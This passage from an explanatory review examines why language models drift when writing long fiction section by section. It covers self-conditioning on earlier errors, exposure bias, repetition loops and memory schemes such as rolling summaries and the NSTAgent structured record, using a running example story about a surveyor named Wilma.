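The best reply to the argument is that a model that reasons before it answers can plan in text. Its reasoning could establish that Rusk moved the stone, that a photograph will prove it, and that the photograph must therefore hang in the hallway in section 2. The model would then predict section 2 from text that includes the ending, much as the puzzle became easy once the models could start from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that writing out intermediate steps can make hard tasks learnable. Their models failed because they had to commit to the first step before writing any of the others.

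Reasoning doesn't automatically help in chained continuation. When asked for the next section, the model tends to reason about that section, and the resulting plan can guide later sections only if it stays in the prompt or someone writes it into an outline. Jung and colleagues turned off the reasoning modes of the models that had them, so the one-event planning horizon they found applies only to planning without that reasoning.

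### Early endings and familiar plots

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may be a second reason sections drift from the overall story. Developers tune the model on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and both usually treat each response as a complete piece of work. A section of a novel should often stop in the middle of things, but a response that does so can look unfinished. Ending with Wilma staring at her map and resolving to try harder makes a single response feel complete, but it works poorly when three sections in a row end that way.

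The evidence that assistants round off each section this way comes mainly from complaints by people who write with them, but researchers have measured related habits. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that models tended to write happier and simpler story arcs than human writers, reach turning points earlier, and use less suspense and fewer setbacks. It tested models of that time and looked at whole stories rather than sections.

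Yun and colleagues found a similar tendency to rush in GPT-4.1-mini. They showed it book summaries a little at a time, reminded it of the unresolved clue, and asked whether the payoff was due. It was right 58% of the time. Of its 252 mistakes, 235 were too early and 17 were too late. Asking repeatedly may encourage the model to say yes too soon, so the imbalance could be smaller in ordinary writing.

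One possible remedy is to tell the model which part of the story it is writing. In *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024), five separate agents write the opening, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution, so only the last has to end the story. Expert readers preferred the results to stories from simpler systems. But other agents had also planned the conflict, characters, setting and plot, so we can't attribute the preference to the division into parts alone.

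The evidence that models fall back on familiar plots is much stronger. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and collected human stories of 200 to 300 words for each. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote stories from the same prompts. Each comparison involved choosing which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a reference story. An automatic method made most of the comparisons, and it agreed with human readers 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

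When a model wrote the reference story, a human's story was a closer match than a model's only 9% to 17% of the time. Even when a human wrote the reference, another human's story was closer than a model's only 31% of the time. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models produce a kind of average story, which resembles many individual human stories but lacks the variety among them.

Simple fixes did little to make the stories more varied. When the researchers showed the models all the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, the results were still much closer to each other than to human work. Raising the temperature made a clear difference for only one tested version, a small OLMo model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preference judgments. That version also repeated its own plots less than any other model in the main comparison. This suggests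 that preference training narrows the range of plots, although the study couldn't include the model from before any assistant training because its stories were incoherent.

The sameness extends to names and settings. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, which included character names, places and professions. Only about 4% of the stories used to tune one of those models, OLMo 3, contained any of these words, so the repetition isn't simply copied from the training data. The paper speculates that the cause might be training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content.

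Most of this work compares separate short stories, so it doesn't show that a long story slides toward a stock plot as it goes on. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it had popular Chinese models continue existing fiction. The continuations tended to follow the same three steps: a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. A familiar plot can protect a story from wandering, since it comes with an ending the model has seen many times. Drift is a greater danger when the premise is unusual. The model has few earlier stories to follow for a surveyor's case about a boundary stone, whereas an unopened letter and an estranged uncle quickly suggest a reconciliation.

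## How earlier mistakes and habits shape the sections that follow

A model that plans only a little way ahead could drift even without making mistakes. Drift can also start with mistakes, and with habits that do no harm the first time. In chained continuation, the model's own writing soon makes up most of the prompt, and the model predicts what is likely to come next in a text of that kind.

### Earlier sections as examples

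Suppose section 4 of Wilma's story ends like this:

> She looked at the map until the lines blurred. Tomorrow she would try harder.

There is little wrong with this ending, but the prompt for section 5 now contains a story whose latest section closes with Wilma and the map, which makes a similar close more likely. If section 5 ends that way, the prompt for section 6 will contain two examples of it. A slow pace or an error can spread the same way. After the whisper in the van, the prompt contains a premise in which Wilma is deaf in her left ear and a more recent scene in which she hears well with it.

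The same process also keeps a story consistent. Carl Rusk keeps his name because earlier sections use it. But the plain loop has no step that separates details worth keeping from accidents.

A single word of a model's earlier output can affect what it writes about something else. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the first answer on the model's behalf, with "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in an otherwise identical one. The first answer shifted the second, although the conversations contained no request for consistency. Removing one particular pattern from the model's activations left at most 17% of the effect.

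### The running-sum experiment

The clearest test of whether a model's errors lead to more errors used arithmetic rather than fiction. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "drive" is 14 and "alone" is −5, the correct totals are 14, then 9. The models had to give each total without writing out any reasoning.

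All but two small models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall wasn't caused by wrong totals carrying forward.

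The cause could be that the growing context is harder to handle or that the mistakes in it lead to new ones. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. The history was equally long in every case, so length can't explain this further drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier ones.

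Larger models stayed much more accurate over many turns. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the history may help. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect.

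It is unclear how far this fix extends to fiction. The researchers read the thinking models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. That works for a sum, which the model can recalculate from the list of words. But a model writing section 8 of Wilma's story has to take the names, the voice and most of the facts from the first seven sections, so it can't avoid their mistakes by ignoring those sections.

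Reasoning didn't fully protect models in a later study either. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was allowed up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. Putting a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply cut accuracy on geometry problems by an average of 37%, and all three models got worse. The earlier answer was a direct suggestion because the model had to solve the same problem again, whereas each turn in the running-sum task brought a new word.

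Nam and colleagues also tested questions with no wrong answer. They sampled 50 replies to each question, first without history and then after showing the model one of its own replies five times. On one set of questions, the average number of different replies fell from 49 to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 42 to 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 48 to 46 for GPT-4.1. A story rarely contains the same passage five times, so these figures probably overstate the effect on fiction. Still, a model's earlier text can narrow its choices without containing an error, as Wilma's map might.

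### Exposure bias

With teacher forcing, a language model practises only on correct text, but in use it has to continue from tokens it chose itself. The resulting loss of quality is called exposure bias. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), Bengio and colleagues formalised the problem in 2015. Sinha and colleagues note that, in the same year, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy because it lets a model practise on its own output.

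Exposure bias and self-conditioning overlap, but they suggest different failures. Exposure bias means that the model handles its mistakes badly because few like them appeared in its training, whereas self-conditioning means that it continues them as a pattern. After the whisper in the van, exposure bias might produce a muddled scene, while self-conditioning might produce a fluent one in which Wilma overhears something else on her left. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) offers a link between them. Tuning on example answers treats every earlier step as correct, so the model gets little practice at recognizing errors in the existing text.

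To measure exposure bias, researchers compare the error a model accumulates on its own text with the error it would accumulate if its own text did no extra harm. *DistillLens* (2026) uses this measure for small models trained to imitate larger ones. If $R(l)$ is the total error over $l$ tokens of the small model's own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ is the error per token without exposure bias, then

$$\text{excess error}=\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}\times100\%$$

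If the baseline predicts a total error of 100 and the model's total is 130, the excess is 30%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, found that the gap between the two totals widened as the output grew longer. This would happen even if the extra error per token stayed the same. The result therefore shows that a model accumulates extra error when it continues its own text, but not that the extra error per token keeps rising.

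These measurements also need a larger model to define what counts as an error, but a story has no such standard, and a sentence the larger model would not have written may still be good. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) notes that Schmidt had already questioned in 2019 how large exposure bias is in open-ended text.

### How repetition feeds on itself

Repetition is easier to measure. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated a sentence, such as "I love oranges", up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token every time. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. The probabilities kept rising with more repeats, then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were already probable at the start, which include much of what a model writes when it always chooses the most probable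 token.

That model had only 750 million parameters, but *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that ten repeats made a sentence much more probable in every larger language model it tested. Repeating a single token was enough to start the effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found something similar in two speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted a new word, "purple," into what a model had said, the more often the model said it in the next 20 seconds.

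Newer text models loop less, but they still do it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics problems and counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token passage appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, and several ordinary chat models rarely looped. But once a reasoning model was in a loop, the probability it assigned to continuing the loop kept rising.

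An experiment with an artificial puzzle suggests how such confidence could arise. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find paths. In one of every thousand training examples, the path was an endless loop. These examples had little effect early in a path. But once the model had gone around a loop a few times, its text resembled those examples, and the probability that it would go around again rose toward 100%.

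Fiction can still collapse completely. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) prints a story about a girl who finds a humming stone. The first eighteen chapters are normal, but the nineteenth breaks down into abstractions like "neighboring townspeople inspiring hope restoration progress" and then repeats itself. Most repetition in stories is milder, like Wilma's three evenings with the map, and a search for identical passages doesn't find it.

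Some of that milder repetition may come from the model's existing preferences rather than from copying. In another version of the puzzle, the model kept returning to a junction where five paths were equally good. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Its second choice was the same on 60% of them, even though the model never wrote that choice down, so copying can't explain all of the repetition. Wilma's map may likewise keep returning because the model tends to end sections on a resolution regardless of the earlier text. Rewriting the end of section 4 and checking whether section 5 changes would test this. If it doesn't change, correcting the earlier text won't break the habit.

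### Recovery matters as much as the first error

A simple model shows what happens when a story can return to its course. Call a story on track if its latest section serves the premise, and off track if it doesn't, as when Wilma drives to the coast to look for her uncle. An on-track story goes off track in the next section with probability 0.05. An off-track story recovers with probability $r$. If $x_t$ is the share of stories that are off track after $t$ steps, then

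$$x_{t+1}=0.05\,(1-x_t)+(1-r)\,x_t$$

Every story starts on track, so 5% are off track after one step. If $r$ is 0.5, half of those recover at the next step, leaving 2.5%. Another 4.75% go off track for the first time, for a total of 7.25%. Continuing the calculation gives these results:

| Chance of recovery per step | Off track after 10 steps | After 40 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
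| 0.5 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| 0 | 40% | 87% | 100% |

The chance of a first error is the same in every row. Without better recovery, that chance would have to fall from 5% to about 1.2% to lower the share off track after ten steps from 33% to 9%. The long-run share off track is $0.05/(0.05+r)$, where $r$ is the chance of recovery, so doubling $r$ eventually helps as much as halving the chance of an error. Over only ten steps, halving the chance of an error helps more, lowering the share from 33% to 18%, while doubling $r$ lowers it to 27%.

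These probabilities are invented, and recovery means only that the latest section is back on track, while the earlier off-track sections remain in the story. Self-conditioning could raise the chance of a new error. It could also make recovery less likely, by making an off-track story look like the one the model is supposed to continue.

In experiments, how well a model recovers from an earlier mistake depends heavily on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model number the records in a ledger, then raised one of its earlier counts by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. A wrong date for Wilma's auction might persist in the same way, though a story also contains other clues to the date.

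*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted an error into one step of a model's reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%, and reached the right answer without correcting it in the remaining 45%.

AI systems can also notice a problem without fixing it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using another model to trace each failure to its source. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such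 teams recover.

Training may improve recovery, but the results are mixed. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of planted errors and their corrections. The models did not improve significantly, and even when they detected their own mistakes, they often repeated them. Nam and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning on questions that included earlier wrong answers. Accuracy after such mistakes was 43% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, although the small models they trained did not reliably get better at correcting themselves over several attempts.

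### Do errors compound exponentially?

According to a popular argument, small errors must pile up and ruin any long output. Arbuzov and colleagues trace the familiar form of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2023. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance that all $n$ tokens are right is $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, a 1,300-token section of Wilma's story would be fully correct about twice in a million attempts.

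Arbuzov and colleagues reply that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens depended on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, the chance of a faultless section would rise to 31%, but the chance of a faultless ten-section story would still be below one in 100,000. Their argument therefore holds only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they propose but have not measured. This may not be true of fiction, because a story keeps adding characters, events and clues.

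The formula also gives only the chance of having no errors at all, so it treats a story with one wrong date as a complete failure, with no way to recover. Suppose each section has a 5% chance of containing an error, whatever came before. The chance of a faultless story falls exponentially, from 60% after ten sections to 13% after forty, while the average number of errors rises linearly, from 0.5 to 2. The errors don't compound, because the fortieth section is no more likely to go wrong than the first.

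A runaway process would produce more errors per word as a story grew. In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues found instead that the number of contradictions rose roughly linearly with length and that they did not cluster toward the end. This is evidence against a runaway process in stories of up to about 10,000 words, but it is limited because the study compares different stories of different lengths and relies on a judge that misses many errors. Wan and Chen found a higher density of errors at 100,000 words than at 10,000, but by default neither of their systems put earlier chapters in the prompt, so this is weak evidence about a model imitating its own prose.

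Other measures also suggest a gradual decline or a plateau. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), scores for following the chapter plan fell unevenly from 65.4% in chapter 2 to 50.8% in the last chapter tested. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues measured how far several models' next-token probabilities departed from those of GPT-4.1 during conversations. The difference fluctuated around a fairly steady level, and reminders of the goal lowered it. Large differences tended to shrink at the next turn, which the researchers took as a sign of recovery, but random noise would produce the same pattern. The conversations also lasted only about ten turns.

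Errors can add up in nearly a straight line even when earlier errors make later ones somewhat more likely. Suppose a section's chance of containing an error is 5% plus half the share of earlier sections that contain one. The chance rises to about 9% by section 10 and then levels off at 10%. The feedback has almost doubled the error rate, but the total number of sections with errors soon grows at a nearly constant rate.

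Suppose instead that each earlier error adds five percentage points. A ten-section story would average 0.63 errors rather than 0.5, a difference a judge could easily miss. A forty-section story would average about 6 rather than 2. The running-sum experiment can't show which version is closer to the truth, because its histories were all the same length, so a larger share of errors always meant a larger number of them.

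## How the story so far is remembered: full text, summaries and structured records

A story can also drift because the model writes a new section without using a fact that an earlier section established. A rolling window may no longer include the cement on Rusk's boots. The full text does include it, but by section 9 the cement is about 7,000 words back, and the model may still not use it.

A larger context window solves only the first problem. A summary or a structured record could help with both because it puts the important facts into a short text, but it can lose or distort some of them.

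### Text that is in the prompt but poorly used

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that models were worse at using a fact in the middle of a long prompt than one near the beginning or the end. Newer models seem less sensitive to position, at least when they only need to find a single sentence. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it. The sentence's position made no notable difference, but performance fell as the surrounding text grew.

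The decline was steeper when the question resembled the hidden sentence less closely, and when the text contained near misses, such as writing advice from a college professor when the question was about a classmate. Novels are full of near misses. Rusk may wear boots in six scenes and come to Wilma's door in three, but only one of those passages mentions cement. The models did better when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences than when the text followed a logical order, as a story does, and Chroma doesn't explain why.

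A further test used 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did better on the short versions, even with reasoning switched on. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history contained no dates for two events, although both dates were there. Chroma, which works on retrieval for AI applications, has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts fail, but it published the code for its tests.

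The full histories contained distracting material, so that comparison can't show whether length is harmful by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between the facts and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems, and checked whether the models could still recite the problem word for word. With the text extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

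Replacing the filler with blank spaces usually reduced the loss but did not remove it. The researchers then blocked two small models from attending to the filler, so only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 percentage points at 30,000 tokens, depending on the task.

GPT-4o lost at most 7 points with 30,000 tokens of blank space, and all of these models are now old, so the figures are little guide to how much current models lose. But the remedy Du and colleagues tried is still relevant. They had the model copy out the facts it needed and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised a small Mistral model's score on mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. A good record of a story could help in the same way.

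Newer models also lose accuracy over long inputs, but at much greater lengths. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with up to a million tokens of input. Each model's overall score for lengths up to a million tokens was on average 24.3% lower than its score for lengths up to 128,000, but the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 8.5%. Finding particular passages was among the abilities that declined most, and GPT-5.2's score on it fell from 88 to 47. Some of the loss came from missing text, because *ATLAS* cut the middle out of any input too long for a model's context window.

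Even a model that can find every fact may not know which facts are still true. Suppose Wilma takes a photograph off the wall, lends it to her uncle and later finds it in his van. The text mentions three locations, and the model has to apply each change in order to know the current one. If $q_0$ is the situation at the start and $m_1,\dots,m_T$ are the changes, the current situation is

$$q_T=m_T(\cdots m_2(m_1(q_0))\cdots)$$

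*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) calls this state tracking and tests it separately from recall. In one task, the model has to follow balls under cups as someone swaps the cups. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, commercial models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect at recall. But on three of the six state-tracking tasks, the models often did no better than a naive baseline, such as a random guess. Tracking a story should be easier, because a novel has far fewer changes to follow than a cup task of that length.

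Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model understands the order of events in a story and what the characters think. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes it as 36 questions about 30 stories, with each story cut to several lengths. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. According to another report in The Decoder, o3 became less accurate on still longer texts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more stable. Both models are from 2025, and with only 36 questions, one answer can change a score by about three points.

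*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on whole novels, with less favourable results. The models had to summarise the plot, describe the story's world and work out how much time had passed. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, or about 48,000 words.

The results of the two tests may differ because a specific question identifies what to look for. A model writing fiction gets less help than in either test, because the instruction "write the next section" doesn't mention the cement.

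Wilma's ten sections total about 13,000 tokens, so length is probably a minor problem for a current model. It matters more for a novel of 100,000 words. But a short prompt doesn't guarantee consistency, since even the much shorter stories in ConStory-Bench contained contradictions.

### How a rolling summary loses facts

Each rewrite of a rolling summary can lose facts. Wan and Chen tested a version called RollSum, in which the model wrote each new summary from the original story prompt, the previous summary and the new chapter. If the model leaves a detail out of one summary, it can't restore that detail in the next unless the new chapter mentions it again.

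Suppose each version of the summary has a 90% chance of keeping the cement. Eight versions come before section 9, so the cement has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of still being there. Before chapter 40 of a novel, the chance would be under 2%. Real summaries don't drop details at random, and a good one would keep whatever seems important. But in section 1 the cement is only dirt on a neighbour's boots, and the model hasn't yet written the event that makes it important.

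Rewriting a summary can also change a fact, which may do more damage than losing it. Wan and Chen trace an example through a 20,000-word fantasy story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The hero, Kaelen, carries a stone that sings whenever he meets another of the chosen heroes, as it does for Nerys in chapter 2 and Cyra in chapter 3. Over several rewrites, the singing became pulsing and humming, and by chapter 8 the summary included the sentence "The stone has never sung for him; it only pulses warmly." When the stone does sing in that chapter, the story presents this as its first song "since the Ember-Scar", although it had already sung for both Nerys and Cyra.

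The summary was 2,644 words long by then, so the model had plenty of room for the two scenes. Replacing "sang" with "hummed" would do little harm in a single summary, but it caused problems later, when the model treated "hummed" as an exact record of what had happened.

A second example comes from a 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates decide who can safely go near it. In chapter 13, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later wrongly described her as "born approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives an exact date of 6 February 1963. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt the year.

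### How NSTAgent keeps its record

Wan and Chen propose replacing the summary with a structured record of separate entries. Their system, NSTAgent (short for Narrative State Tracking Agent), starts from a fixed outline and writes one chapter at a time. Each prompt contains the original story prompt, the outline, the current record and the target length of the chapter, but no earlier prose. The record, which they call the narrative state, has three parts:

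- **Character snapshots** describe each character's current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- **Past events** are completed events that could affect the plot later and are not already in the outline.
- **Future requirements** are the promises that the story has made but not yet kept.

After finishing a chapter, the model submits one update. If $C_t$, $P_t$ and $F_t$ are the three parts after chapter $t$, the update works as follows:

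$$C_t=C_{t-1}\triangleleft \Delta C_t$$

$$P_t=P_{t-1}\cup \Delta P_t$$

$$F_t=(F_{t-1}\cup \Delta F_t^{+})\setminus \Delta F_t^{-}$$

The first line replaces the snapshot of any character in the update and adds new characters. The second adds events and never removes any. The third adds new promises and deletes those fulfilled in the chapter.

Suppose Wilma's story stays with the boundary case. In section 2, Rusk says that the cement comes from mending his henhouse step. In section 3, Wilma goes to look at the step and finds that nobody has touched it. The update could look like this:

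| Part of the record | Before section 3 | Update after section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | **Wilma:** at home on Monday night; deaf in her left ear; unsure whether to believe Rusk | **Replace Wilma:** at Rusk's farm on Tuesday morning; deaf in her left ear; knows that Rusk lied |
| Past events | **Boots:** Rusk had wet cement on his boots and said he had been mending his henhouse step | **Add henhouse:** the step is old, cracked and dry |
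| Future requirements | **Check step:** find out whether Rusk mended it. **Explain cement:** show where it came from | **Add confrontation:** Wilma has to face Rusk with the lie. **Remove check step** |

The prompt for section 4 will contain Wilma's new snapshot, the two past events, and the two remaining promises. The entry about the boots will stay unchanged for the rest of the story, whereas a summary might soon shorten it to "Rusk behaved suspiciously".

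Facts in the character snapshots are easier to lose, because each update replaces a whole entry. If the model had left out Wilma's deaf ear, only the premise would still mention it. A fact that first appeared in a chapter, such as Dr. Vale's year of birth, wouldn't be in the premise either. But a snapshot is much shorter than a summary of the whole plot, so the model has less to copy correctly.

NSTAgent can also consult the original prose. For each chapter, it may read up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches. A search returns up to eight short passages, ranked by how well their words match the query. Another tool can correct a passage in an earlier chapter, but the models rarely used it.

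The record keeps growing because past events stay in it. In one story of 110,700 words, the final record contained 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open promises. It was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length.

### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with the rolling summary on 100 story prompts, or 50 at the longest length. Both systems used the same outline for each story. The CED scores below include every reported contradiction, but the judge searched only about the last 10,000 words of the longer stories.

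| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.69 | 7.22 |

With DeepSeek, NSTAgent's score was 30% lower than the rolling summary's at 10,000 words and 39% lower at 100,000. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger model, the two scores differed by 0.17 at 10,000 words, which is well within the noise, but NSTAgent's was 23% lower at 100,000. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can fit most of what matters in a 10,000-word story into an ordinary summary, so a structured record adds little at that length.

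NSTAgent's advantage with longer stories doesn't seem to come from the choice of prompts, because it also appears when all four lengths use the same 50 prompts. But the judge was the only reader, reported some errors more than once, and belongs to the same family as one of the writing models, so the comparison between the systems is more reliable than the absolute scores. The judge still reported about seven contradictions per 10,000 words in stories written with the record.

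The record helped most with exact facts. In DeepSeek's longest stories, the density of confused names fell from 0.75 with the summary to 0.19 with NSTAgent, and contradictions about what characters remembered fell from 2.09 to 1.05.

The list of promises was less successful. The density of abandoned threads fell from 1.18 to 0.85 with DeepSeek but only from 1.94 to 1.90 with GPT-5.6 Luna. By the end of a 100,000-word story, the list still contained about nine open promises on average with either model. Some may have been left open on purpose, and the story may have kept others without the model removing them from the list. Still, listing the cement as an open promise doesn't ensure that the story will explain it.

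To find out which part of NSTAgent mattered, Wan and Chen removed either the record or the tools for looking back at earlier chapters. They did this with DeepSeek at 20,000 words:

| Version | CED |
|---|---|
| Record and tools | 8.35 |
| Tools only | 9.40 |
| Record only | 9.79 |
| Rolling summary | 10.92 |

The system seems to work better with both the record and the tools than with either alone. Without the record, the model read and searched earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31, but still left more plot threads unresolved. Without the tools, it made more errors in factual details and timelines.

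The ablation doesn't clearly support Wan and Chen's argument that most of the benefit comes from the record. The version with only the tools scored slightly better than the version with only the record, although the gap is too small to rank them. Wan and Chen base their argument partly on GPT-5.6 Luna, which improved on the summary while hardly ever searching, but the model also used the other tool, which reads an earlier chapter, about 28 times in a 100,000-word story.

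The record cost about as much as the summary. Averaged over completed stories from five prompts, a 100,000-word story written using DeepSeek cost $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with the rolling summary. NSTAgent sent more than three times as much input, about 7.5 million tokens, because it resends the record at every step. Most of that input qualified for the provider's discount on repeated text. Without the discount, NSTAgent would have cost $2.28 and the summary about $1.64.

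The study doesn't test a system that puts all the earlier chapters in each prompt, which is now the obvious alternative. Forty chapters of 2,500 words come to about 133,000 tokens and fit easily into a million-token window. Sending all the earlier chapters with the request for each new one would take about 2.6 million input tokens, roughly a third of what NSTAgent used. That total grows with the square of the story's length, so this method would eventually become expensive. But at 100,000 words, the case for a record depends on whether models use it better than the full text.

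The full text also contains the story's voice, along with any bad habits the model may imitate. A structured record contains neither, so it might keep the model from writing a fourth evening scene with Wilma and the map, but it would also give the model little of her dry narration to match.

### Errors that the record preserves

An entry that never changes is useful only if it is correct. Wan and Chen examined the pair of 10,000-word stories by GPT-5.6 Luna in which NSTAgent did worst compared with the rolling summary. The judge found 15 contradictions in NSTAgent's version and 6 in the other. Both are horror stories about a priest whose superior ordered him to perform an exorcism. In NSTAgent's version, the superior is Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from chapter 4 on. The model entered the new name into the record, and "Armitage" never appeared again.

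The same model writes both the chapter and the update, and nothing checks new entries against the earlier text. The model could have searched for the bishop's name, but it would have needed a reason to check the one it had just used. The summary wasn't responsible for the other story's consistency, because the model never renamed the bishop in that story.

Wan and Chen suggest checking new entries against the chapters they come from. This would catch mistakes made in copying from a chapter to the record. Chapter 4 does use the name Haldane, so the check would catch that error only if it also covered the earlier chapters.

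### Other kinds of memory

Retrieval leaves the old text unchanged and brings back only the passages that seem relevant. This avoids the errors of paraphrase, but the model, or the program around it, has to search for the right thing. A search for "cement" would find Rusk's boots. A search for "who moved the boundary stone" might not, because the passage doesn't contain the words "moved", "boundary" or "stone". And if Wilma's deaf ear is no longer mentioned in the model's prompt, nothing there would prompt a search for it. Retrieval can still be worthwhile, since the tools-only version of NSTAgent had fewer errors than the rolling summary.

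A knowledge graph stores the story as short statements about how people, places and things are related, such as "Rusk lives next to Wilma". DOME builds such a graph from each chapter and, before writing the next one, retrieves statements about matching characters and objects. The graph makes individual facts easy to find, but breaking prose into statements takes many model calls. Wan and Chen found that DOME made about 3,500 calls for a 10,000-word story and cost 76 cents, compared with 68 calls and 17 cents for NSTAgent.

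Despite the extra work, DOME had the highest contradiction density of the five methods with both models in their tests. But they ran it on only 20 prompts because of the cost and had to adapt its code. They also tested DOME as a whole, so its poor score doesn't show that graphs are a bad way to remember a story.

The system in *ConWriter* adds a check before anything enters its memory, which has two parts. One holds what should stay the same throughout the story, including the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' fixed attributes and the style. The other holds events, current states, relationships, the timeline and unresolved matters. Because the fixed part is separate, an update to Wilma's location can't accidentally erase the record that she is deaf in one ear.

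Before each scene, the system works out what has to be true at the start, what the scene has to change and what it must not change. For the drive in section 7, the lists might be:

- **True at the start:** Wilma is deaf in her left ear, and the auction is at noon on Friday.
- **Must change:** Wilma learns what her father did.
- **Must not change:** Her hearing and the date of the auction stay the same.

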